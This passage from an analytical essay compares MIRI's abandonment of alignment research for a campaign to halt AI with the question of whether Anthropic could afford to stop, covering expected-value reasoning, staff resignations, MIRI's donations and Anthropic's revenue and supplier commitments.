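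In November Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run without waiting for competitors, which would make little sense if a lone slowdown achieved nothing. He said the company's voluntary measures demonstrated its belief in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. He was in effect accepting, on a small scale, that one company can influence others by holding itself back.

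### Stopping as a warning

Some critics think Anthropic should apply that idea on a much larger scale. When an AI company warns that its technology could kill everyone, listeners can suspect it of advertising how powerful its products are. They could not easily make that accusation if the company gave up most of its business. Stopping alone might therefore convince governments of the danger when years of essays and testimony had not.

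According to this argument, the more a company loses by stopping, the more convincing its warning becomes. The billions Anthropic would lose discourage it from stopping, but they would also make its exit effective. MIRI could never send such a signal, because it had no fortune to give up and its pessimism surprised nobody.

How likely governments would have to be to respond depends on how much good they would do and how much harm would follow if they did nothing. Leaving the company's own losses aside, stopping lowers the overall risk when

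chance of a response > harm if nobody responds ÷ (harm if nobody responds + benefit if they do).

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the company continues. Stopping lowers the risk to 10% if it leads to an effective agreement and raises it to 22% if careless rivals take over. The possible harm from stopping is then two percentage points and the possible benefit is ten, so the company should stop if the chance of an agreement is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If careless rivals would raise the risk to 25%, the chance of an agreement has to be above a third.

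People who disagree about one lab stopping alone mostly disagree about these quantities. Gan's model of three racing labs implies that the harm might not exist, because the other two labs slow down somewhat when the third drops back. But the labs in the model are all equally careful, so it leaves out the reckless rival that worries Anthropic.

A short story that circulated online in the spring of 2026, written as a news report, describes the warning succeeding. Anthropic stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones, explaining only that its safety techniques are not yet adequate. Within two days, technology companies lose more than $800 billion in market value, five countries call for emergency negotiations, and China's foreign ministry expresses deep concern. The author invented all of these events, along with the analysts and employees in the story and the reactions attributed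 to real politicians and executives.

One reader of the story objected that Anthropic would never pause on such vague grounds. It would pause because something specific had frightened its researchers, and it would expect the same thing to frighten researchers elsewhere. The reader argued that if reporters had to ask why the company had paused, the warning had already failed. OpenAI's board had learned this in 2023, when it fired Altman without producing evidence that others found convincing.

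Another reader doubted that five governments would act so quickly. This reader said that the pause would look irrational given the evidence in the story, and that Anthropic's safety research would collapse once the company could no longer afford computing power. The reader then sketched a pause that might work. In this version, Anthropic finds that its newest model is dangerous and that several independent safeguards have failed at once. It spends weeks trying every repair it knows, under growing pressure to release something. Outside evaluators confirm the problem, and Anthropic learns privately that its rivals have seen similar behavior. Anthropic stops indefinitely only after all of this, and Amodei asks Congress for a halt that binds everyone.

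The author conceded that the reactions were implausibly fast and that so many of them were unlikely to happen together. The author also thought adequate legislation was less than 50% likely even if governments made a serious effort. The author's main claim was only that a lone pause would be a major event with large effects, so people should not talk as if it would change nothing. On the collapse of safety research, the author guessed that studying existing models would cost far less than training new ones.

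Although a story can't be used to predict how governments would behave, the exchange shows that a sacrifice is not enough without evidence that other people can check. Such evidence can be hard to produce. After a year or more of work on its biological tests, Anthropic could not say either that the danger was low or that it was high.

Coxon's resignation is a small real example. He was 27, had worked at Anthropic for four months, and gave up shares he had not yet earned. Mint reported that his post drew more than 125 million views. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and NPR noted responses from lawmakers in both parties. Amodei published his essay that same week, and Altman said he agreed with it.

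One employee's exit did not cause all this. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the industry, and OpenAI's leaders had issued warnings a few days before Coxon did. But if a junior researcher's departure could attract that much notice at the right moment, a leading company's departure from the race would very likely attract some. Attention still falls far short of a binding agreement, though, and only an agreement would justify the gamble in the calculation above.

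Coxon wrote that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. If he is right, other companies are more likely to respond if one stops alone than they were when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, so a company that decides by expected effect should be more willing to stop first.

### What each organization thinks is possible

The other, simpler explanation is that MIRI lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time, and Anthropic didn't. MIRI's own account supports this, though MIRI also cites a greater hope that governments would agree to a halt.

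The order of events helps to separate those two reasons, since MIRI's research was shrinking for about two years before a new program replaced it. Disappointment with the research seems to have been enough to end the old program. It was not enough to start a new one, which had to wait until MIRI saw something else that might work. Belief got MIRI to stop, and expected effect decided what it did next. (This relies on MIRI's description of its own motives, and organizations tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were.)

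Amodei's promise to stop also rests on belief. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever lost its belief in the third. The promise does not depend on competitors stopping too.

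Amodei's promise is compatible with Anthropic's argument about rivals, even though those rivals would presumably carry on. Staying in the race to make AI safer helps only if a developer's care can make a difference. If safe AI turned out to be impossible, Anthropic's model would be as dangerous as anyone else's, and beating a careless company to it would achieve nothing. The argument about rivals therefore depends on the belief that alignment is possible, and Amodei's promise applies if that belief turns out to be wrong.

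The promise does not cover the scenario that led MIRI to change course, in which alignment takes, say, 20 years and smarter-than-human AI takes three. Amodei's answer is to slow down, but he has not said how far behind safety research would have to fall for him to favor stopping instead.

Anthropic set a stricter standard in 2023, writing that it should always act on the assumption that it may be in a pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not." This puts the burden of proof on those who think alignment is manageable. Amodei's later promise reverses that burden, since the company now continues unless it becomes convinced that safety cannot be achieved.

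Three years later, the evidence falls short of the 2023 standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The review was fairly light and relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A low risk that depends on limited capability will not last as models improve, and it is little evidence of whether alignment is solvable.

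Anthropic, then, should still act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario, by its own rule. The rule is less demanding than it seems, because assuming that safety *may* be unattainable is a reason to look for evidence, warn people and move cautiously. Anthropic can say it has done all three.

Some of Anthropic's own safety researchers sound close to MIRI. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly backed his warning, gave his own estimate of more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." That week, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called Hubinger the company's alignment-science lead, while Hindustan Times, citing his LinkedIn profile, called him its alignment stress-testing team lead. Both described him as still working at Anthropic, and unlike Coxon he did not announce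 that he was leaving.

Hubinger said that the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He had made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues. He judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. He thanked Kaplan, among others, for comments, so at least one of Anthropic's founders had seen the case for pessimism a few months before the company dropped its pledge.

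These statements show that many people at Anthropic are frightened, which counts against the simplest version of the belief explanation, that the company keeps building because its people aren't afraid. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced models, has said publicly that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. If a belief separates Anthropic from MIRI, it would have to be the more specific belief that alignment may still be solved in time and that Anthropic's presence makes this more likely.

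The people who left and the people who stayed differ in much the same way. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*, Benton called Hubinger's estimate sincere and described many former colleagues as terrified. He wanted to inform the public from outside. Hubinger, who was about as worried, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. They seem to agree about the danger but to have chosen different places to work on reducing it.

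Neither departure shows that Anthropic has already given up safety for speed. Coxon said that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what growing pressure would do. Benton came closer to the cost explanation, writing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high."

### Whether belief is independent of money

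Money may influence what people believe, whereas the argument so far assumes that they form their beliefs before considering the financial consequences. If money shapes what a company's leaders believe, their sincere beliefs and financial interests will favor the same decisions, and nobody will be able to tell from their statements which of the two determines what they do.

Money can do this without changing anyone's mind, by changing who works at a company. The selection that shapes who founds frontier companies also shapes who stays at them, because some employees who lose faith in the project leave. Coxon and Benton had doubts and left. Each such exit slightly raises the remaining staff's average confidence in the company's strategy, even if no individual has become more confident. After enough exits, leaders who consult their most worried employees may hear only from people who think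 the company should continue.

Money can also affect a person's judgment directly. Anthropic's senior staff hold shares whose value depends on the company's growth, but the evidence suggests that this hasn't made them less worried about the danger. Marks said that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," and Coxon reported that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press express fear in private. These are two people's impressions, and early employees may have been more worried than most when they joined. Still, if wealth made people complacent about extinction, the richest employees should be the calmest, and apparently they aren't.

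Financial interest can more easily distort the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than beliefs about whether AI is dangerous. Outsiders constantly argue with Anthropic's leaders about the danger. For example, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticizing the company's risk-taking just before its share sale. Whether Anthropic's presence makes the world safer is much harder to check, because nobody can observe the world without it. An employee who believes it does can be terrified of AI and hold valuable shares without feeling any conflict. The whole argument from effect depends on this belief, and the company's staff have a strong financial reason to hold it.

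MIRI also has an interest in its own conclusions. When a research program stalls, its researchers can more comfortably conclude that the problem is too hard for anyone than that their own approach was wrong. An organization that raises money by warning of extinction would also struggle to tell its donors that the danger had receded. MIRI's pessimism may still be correct, and so may Amodei's confidence that safe AI is possible. But these interests are a reason to give less weight to what the two organizations say about themselves and more to what they have given up.

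## What MIRI's change cost in research, staff and donations

MIRI spent less than $8 million in every year through 2025, so it had far less to lose by changing course than a frontier company would. But it gave up work that its donors had been funding, without knowing whether they would fund anything else, and some of its researchers lost jobs that were hard to replace.

### How the research ended

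In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that MIRI's main research program had "largely failed," since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. The program began in 2017 and looked for a new way to build advanced AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments behind today's models. Soares could not tell whether the theory was flawed, the problem was too hard or MIRI had gone about it badly.

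Some of the staff on the program left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to new experiments. Evan Hubinger, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, was a MIRI researcher at the time. MIRI still paid him a salary in 2022, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

When MIRI ended this program, it gave up little that its leaders still valued. Outsiders can't easily check the leaders' judgment because MIRI had kept most of the work secret.

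MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, then took up communications and governance work in 2023. It announced Malo Bourgon as its new chief executive that October (MIRI, 2023), and in January 2024 it set out the new strategy in full.

In the January announcement, Bourgon also recounted MIRI's earlier changes of strategy. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It later spent several years building communities of people interested in such risks, then moved to theoretical research in 2013 and to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. Bourgon wrote that if a typical MIRI belief or strategy proved wrong, the organization should just drop it. This habit probably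 makes each change easier, because staff and donors know that another may come.

The research that MIRI ended in 2024 was harder to give up. Its Agent Foundations team worked on the theory of agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. In June, MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time.

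MIRI still described some of the team's work as "stellar." In comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The same employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. If this assessment is fair, MIRI gave up a successful line of research because it looked too slow, as well as one that had failed.

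### The researchers who left

Abram Demski, a former member of the Agent Foundations team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting had since taken up more of it. He had started a Patreon page but did not expect it to become his main income.

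Demski planned to continue much the same research, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main question was when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. He also hoped that leaving would let him work more openly, since MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out and he thought it had slowed the research.

MIRI had considered gentler options, such as giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group that used MIRI's legal status and raised its own earmarked donations. MIRI may also have paid the researchers severance. Its 2024 tax filing lists about $355,000 in "other" compensation for Demski and his teammate Scott Garrabrant together, but less than $30,000 each for most of the staff listed. Severance would explain the difference, but ProPublica's summary doesn't include a reason for it.

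One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the decision, but then concluded that the researchers would do better in their own organization, with its own budget and agenda, than in one that had lost hope in their work. Another supporter thought that funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics might now pay for the research. But a new network that applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members received relatively little, and the researchers had to apply for money separately.

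Critics found the decision odd for an organization that wants to halt AI development, because the point of a halt is to use the extra time, most obviously for the kind of research MIRI had just given up. One critic argued that the goal should be to maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of useful discoveries during it, so a longer delay achieves nothing if the rate falls to zero.

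The same reasoning shows how MIRI could still come out ahead. Suppose the team supplied one hundredth of the field's useful progress and all of its work stopped. The field would then need about 1% more time to discover as much. In the fall of 2023, MIRI's researchers expected human-level AI in a median of nine years. On that estimate, MIRI's new work would make up for the loss if it delayed such AI by about a month:

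9 years × (1 ÷ 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.09 years.

If the team had supplied a tenth of the field's progress, the delay would have to be a full year. The calculation also assumes that all research is interchangeable, and the team's admirers would disagree. If alignment depends on theory that few other people are working on, the loss was much larger than one would expect from the team's size.

A MIRI employee replied to the critics that the organization still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. Its leaders had too little hope in Agent Foundations to keep paying for it, though the employee thought it was good that the work existed. Soares and Yudkowsky also think that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present intelligence. They would use a halt to find ways of making people smarter, then leave alignment to those smarter people. One critic pointed out that those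 people would presumably still want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the new priorities. In a note attached to the January 2024 announcement, one employee argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. For the next one to three years, this employee expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation.

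One reader of the announcement worried that MIRI might gain little political influence while discouraging other people from doing technical research. That effect would be hard to measure, since nobody can count the people who would otherwise have become researchers.

### Two years of rebuilding

MIRI published no newsletter between July 2022 and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In December 2024, a reader complained that MIRI's year-end update gave barely any details of the year's work, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. A member of the communications team conceded the point and explained that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up," which meant hiring, moving to a larger office and starting long projects that were not yet public. The staff member thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

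MIRI was publicly active in 2023, when Yudkowsky's article and talk appeared and Bourgon took part in a Senate forum on AI. But the first large products of the new strategy, the book and a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, came out only in 2025. MIRI spent about $13.4 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, and a good part of that must have gone into preparation. MIRI thought human-level AI might be only a few years away, so the lost time may have mattered more than the money.

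The new strategy also needed different people. One reader of the January announcement, who welcomed the change, wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy and outreach. MIRI dealt with this largely by hiring. In December 2025, for example, MIRI (2025) welcomed Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, to its governance team. Its communications team then had roughly seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and had grown to 13 people by the following spring, according to *MIRI Newsletter 125*, 4o4-ai's summary of MIRI's next newsletter.

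MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book cost far more than any income from it, even though the book became a bestseller.

American tax law also limits how much charities can lobby, which matters much more to a campaigning group than to a research institute. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so it generally pays no income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. By default, the IRS, the federal tax agency, considers whether lobbying is a substantial part of a charity's activities, taking into account the time and money spent on lobbying. A charity that lobbies too much in any year may lose its tax exemption, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe tax themselves.

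A charity can choose a more predictable test based on spending alone, which the IRS explains in *Measuring lobbying activity*. If the charity spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its mission, it may spend $225,000 on lobbying plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. On a budget of $7.1 million, which is about what MIRI spent in 2025, the allowance would be

$225,000 + 5% × $5,600,000 = $505,000,

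or about 7% of the total. A guide by MultiState adds that no more than a quarter of the allowance, here about $126,000, may go toward asking the general public to influence legislation. A charity that exceeds its limit in a given year must pay a tax of 25% on the excess. The allowance never rises above $1 million, however large the charity becomes.

These rules complicate MIRI's new strategy but do not prevent it, because they cover only attempts to influence legislation, which are just part of MIRI's work. They do not cover a book that warns of superintelligence without asking readers to support a particular law, and they exempt nonpartisan research. MIRI says that its charitable status somewhat limits its policy programs, and that it works closely with groups that can legally lobby more.

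### The windfall that paid for the change

MIRI could afford several years of searching and rebuilding because of the money it received in 2021. The table shows its finances in millions of dollars, from the tax filings that ProPublica collected.

| Year | Gifts and grants received | Expenses | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
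| 2021 | 25.8 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

MIRI's own figures for 2019 to 2023 are almost the same, with yearly expenses between $5.4 million and $7.7 million. The gifts it received in 2021 slightly exceeded its total spending from 2021 through 2024. MIRI has said that donors with cryptocurrency wealth have historically given it substantial support in boom years, and 2021 was a boom year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is the second-largest donor listed in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, with $5.4 million in total.

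If MIRI had received only as much in 2021 as in 2020, it would have had about $18 million less and would have run out of money during 2024 unless it had cut its spending or asked its donors for more. Many nonprofits never receive such a windfall and would have to persuade supporters to pay for a new plan before carrying it out, which makes changing course riskier for them than it was for MIRI.

The windfall does not explain why MIRI began to change, however, because it came later and MIRI could not have counted on it. When MIRI announced the failure of its main research in December 2020, its net assets would have lasted about 15 months at that year's rate of spending. An organization that put its finances first would have been reluctant to tell donors such news then. MIRI did not even hold a fundraiser that winter, saying it would make its case once its plans were more solid. It did have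 some reason to feel secure, since it had just received $4.38 million in a single year from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.

MIRI had no shareholders or lenders expecting a return, so it could pay for its new work with money that donors had given while it was still mainly a research organization.

By the end of 2024, MIRI was living largely off its savings. It earned slightly more from its investments that year than it received in gifts. It projected year-end reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, thanks partly to a strong stock market and lower spending than planned. Over the next year it spent about $7.1 million, and it expected to have $10 million left before any new gifts. That would last 15 months at its 2026 budget of about $8 million. MIRI aims to hold two years of reserves, or $16 million at that rate, so it set out to raise the missing $6 million.

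Including the matching grant, the December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, 57% of its goal. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the rest, and the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterward. With the $10 million MIRI already expected to have, this came to about $26 million, enough for more than three years. In early December 2026, none of the six latest posts on MIRI's updates page announced another fundraiser.

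### Whether the old supporters stayed

The fundraiser was MIRI's first since 2019, and so its first real test of whether donors would fund the new strategy. It raised $1.8 million before matching. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of that, or about $7,200 each on average. Another 195 new donors gave the rest, about $3,500 each on average.

These figures leave out everyone who stopped giving, so they don't show whether old supporters stayed. That would require knowing how many people gave in, say, 2019 and what share of them gave again in 2025. MIRI counts 4,872 contributors over its whole history, so the 155 are about 3% of them. Many of the others may have given a small sum long ago, and any charity would have lost them by now. Six years without a fundraiser would also reduce the number of donors, even if the charity's work stayed the same. MIRI said that weak cryptocurrency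 prices in late 2025 might have reduced donations.

The low donations from 2022 through 2024 are just as hard to interpret. Donors gave about $3.4 million over those three years, as much as the 2025 fundraiser raised including matching funds. They may have been losing interest, but MIRI was hardly asking them for money, and in 2024 it told them it did not urgently need any.

Some potential donors dislike how MIRI operates. In the comments on the 2025 fundraiser, one asked for a list of outputs and budgets and for examples of past successes and failures. A MIRI employee answered that the organization wants to be free to try unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who would rather buy "a specific known product" should send it less money. MIRI already had this attitude before it changed course, so it would have lost some of these donors even if it had stayed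 with research.

MIRI's finances depend far more on a few very large gifts than on the number of donors. Moskovitz supplied 61% of the $16.3 million from the fundraiser and the two later gifts, while the 350 or so donors to the fundraiser supplied 11%. Open Philanthropy, the largest contributor in MIRI's history with $15.9 million, has made its grants mainly from the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. So the fortune that paid for much of MIRI's old research is now paying for its campaign. But MIRI could not have known that this would happen when it changed course, and one person's decision is weak evidence of what other large donors would have done.

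### Donors who also invested in Anthropic

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic when it raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that round. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which provided MIRI's matching grant, and has given MIRI another $1.6 million under his own name.

MIRI does not seem to depend on the success of Anthropic, whose work it wants to stop. Both men were rich before Anthropic existed, Moskovitz as a co-founder of Facebook, and grantmakers they fund were already supporting MIRI in 2020. There is also no sign that their investments have softened MIRI's message. MIRI had been calling for a halt to frontier development for almost three years by the time Moskovitz gave his $10 million, so he can hardly have expected it to spare Anthropic.

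The overlap shows that people who have invested in a frontier company may still fund a campaign that would destroy much of the company's value if it succeeded. This is weak evidence against the crudest version of the cost explanation, in which people never act against their financial interests. It is weak because a $10 million gift is probably small next to the value of an early stake in Anthropic, and the campaign may well fail.

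The risk to MIRI's funding comes later. If Anthropic shares become a large part of the wealth of MIRI's main donors, a successful campaign for a halt would leave those donors with less to give. They could also stop giving if they came to dislike what MIRI says about Anthropic, and MIRI would struggle to replace their money with small donations.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were donors to MIRI, so neither lost anything he owned when it ended its research. Both would lose money if Anthropic stopped selling its models, though, assuming they still hold their shares in the company.

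## What a company would lose in revenue and still owe on contracts

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 2,000 times MIRI's budget for the whole year. By November it had committed to pay suppliers about $900 billion, almost all for computing power and supporting infrastructure. If the company stopped, its customers could leave within months, but some of its supplier contracts run until 2045.

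The loss would depend on what Anthropic stopped. It could stop training larger models but keep refining and selling its current ones. It could also hold back new releases, leaving customers with today's models, or stop all sales.

### A profitable product and an expensive research program

Anthropic's costs have recently grown faster than its sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity it had bought under expensive short-term contracts. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become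 more valuable as the company did.

Anthropic had a small operating loss even though its product is very profitable. In the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. It spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. The company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees it pays to partners that resell its models.

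At the end of June, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the prospectus passages that Zvi quoted. The total, $131.7 billion, was almost the same three months later. The November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company, as Hindustan Times reported, and the rest went to existing shareholders.

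Some accounts give higher figures for the sale because they include other money. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) included a separate private investment of $26 billion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) noted that the banks running the sale could buy another $12.2 billion of shares. Counting the private investment but not the banks' option, Anthropic has about $237 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever it has spent since September.

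### What each kind of stop would cost

If Anthropic stopped training larger models, its income might rise at first. The company says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could use its research computers to serve them. It could also stop buying short-term capacity, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Without that expense, and with all else equal, the operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $4.4 billion. Research and internal use took up at least two thirds of Anthropic's computing in the first half of the year, so it could probably have managed without the extra capacity if it had not been training new models.

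The company would start losing revenue when rivals released better models. Sales to customers who pay as they use the models made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These customers can send their next request to another company without canceling anything. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that two customers supplied a fifth of revenue and that many large buyers had no long-term contract.

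Anthropic also depends on its competitors to reach customers. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three develop their own models and could steer business customers toward them.

Still, Patel's guess that profits would last two months after a halt looks too low. Zvi thought Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' during the third quarter, yet its revenue grew by almost half. This is only modest evidence that customers are loyal, because Anthropic was still releasing models in a fast-growing market. But rivals would also need enough computing capacity to take on its customers, and capacity is scarce. Observer cited an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that the company receives 55% of what businesses spend on language model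 APIs. Other developers could hardly absorb all of that in a few weeks.

Holding back new releases as well would make revenue fall sooner. A developer that has stopped training larger models can still refine its existing ones. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with the previous version. Without improvements like this, Anthropic would have to sell an aging model at a discount. It could halve its prices and still cover the cost of serving customers, but its revenue would also halve unless customers bought more. Holding back releases would save almost nothing beyond what Anthropic saved by stopping training, because it would already have paid to develop the models it held back.

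If Anthropic ended sales, it would lose about $184 million of revenue a day at the third-quarter rate. It would stop paying reseller fees and could cut its marketing, but it would save little on the computers that serve customers, because it has already agreed to pay for most of its future capacity.

### Why estimates of the debt to suppliers differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's commitments anywhere from about $450 billion to $900.9 billion. The totals differ because the company kept signing contracts as the reports came out and because reporters counted different things.

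Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in late September and reported, in an article CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, that Anthropic had agreements worth at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. Anthropic would owe about 80% of this whether or not it used the capacity. The Wall Street Journal, which saw a draft in October, gave a lower figure of about $450 billion because it counted only cloud computing agreements and left out other obligations, such as equipment leases. Anthropic cannot cancel most of the cloud agreements.

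Fortune put Anthropic's computing commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). It started with $417 billion of agreements and added $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, left the overall total blank. MarketWatch then arrived at $807 billion by combining firm commitments with spending that might never happen, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

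Anthropic supplied the missing figure a week later, reporting $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Another amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. That total still excludes the additional Google chips that Fortune had counted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

The table shows the largest contracts in billions of dollars and how Anthropic could get out of them.

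| Supplier | Draft reported in September | By November | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 121.3 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | about 161 | Only after a default |
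| SpaceX | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | With 90 days' notice, after an initial period |

Sean (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the difference if its spending falls below the minimum. Using less capacity would therefore not lower the bill from either company. Anthropic has promised the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, an average of about $34 billion a year, or half its revenue at the third-quarter pace.

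About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain. Anthropic reported that this part is subject to termination rights that can already be exercised, or to conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as securing financing, buildings or regulatory approval.

### How long the money would last

For a first estimate, suppose that $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, or $89.5 billion a year, and that Anthropic had no revenue. The cash it held in June would last

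$131.7 billion ÷ $89.5 billion a year ≈ 1.5 years.

With the money from the share sale and the private investment, the company would last about 2.6 years. MIRI aims to hold two years of reserves, so by this measure the two organizations are about equally secure.

The payments are uneven. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the November 10 amendment. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to have incurred $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months after the first year, an average of $117 billion a year. Almost all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

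Judging by its third-quarter results, Anthropic also spends roughly $5 billion a year on salaries and other running costs, not counting pay in shares. Another 19 cents of each dollar of revenue goes to marketing and partners' fees. The table applies these figures and the payment schedule to a stop that began at the end of September, with the $237 billion already in the bank.

| What happens after the stop | How long the money lasts |
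|---|---|
| Revenue stays at its third-quarter level | 4.2 years |
| Revenue falls by half at once | 3.0 years |
| Revenue ends | 2.3 years |
| Revenue ends and all conditional or terminable contracts lapse | 2.8 years |
| Revenue ends and resale recovers half the cost of the contracts | 4.1 years |

These rough figures assume level payments between late 2027 and 2030. The payments will probably start lower and rise as new data centers open, which would make the money last a little longer.

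The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because Anthropic would run out of money around the end of 2030 even if it kept every customer. It signed its contracts expecting to grow. At its third-quarter pace, it would earn slightly less than it owes suppliers in the year to September 2027, and far less than it owes them after that. A company with these contracts cannot afford to stop growing for long, whether it stops out of caution or because it has fallen behind.

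The similarity to MIRI's reserves is also misleading. MIRI could spend its last dollar and close without owing much to anyone, but if Anthropic ended sales and paid its bills for 2.3 years, it would run out of money and still have about $675 billion of commitments. MIRI also uses its reserves to pay people to do the work it now considers most important, whereas Anthropic would spend most of its reserves on computers it had stopped using.

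### Ways to make the money last longer

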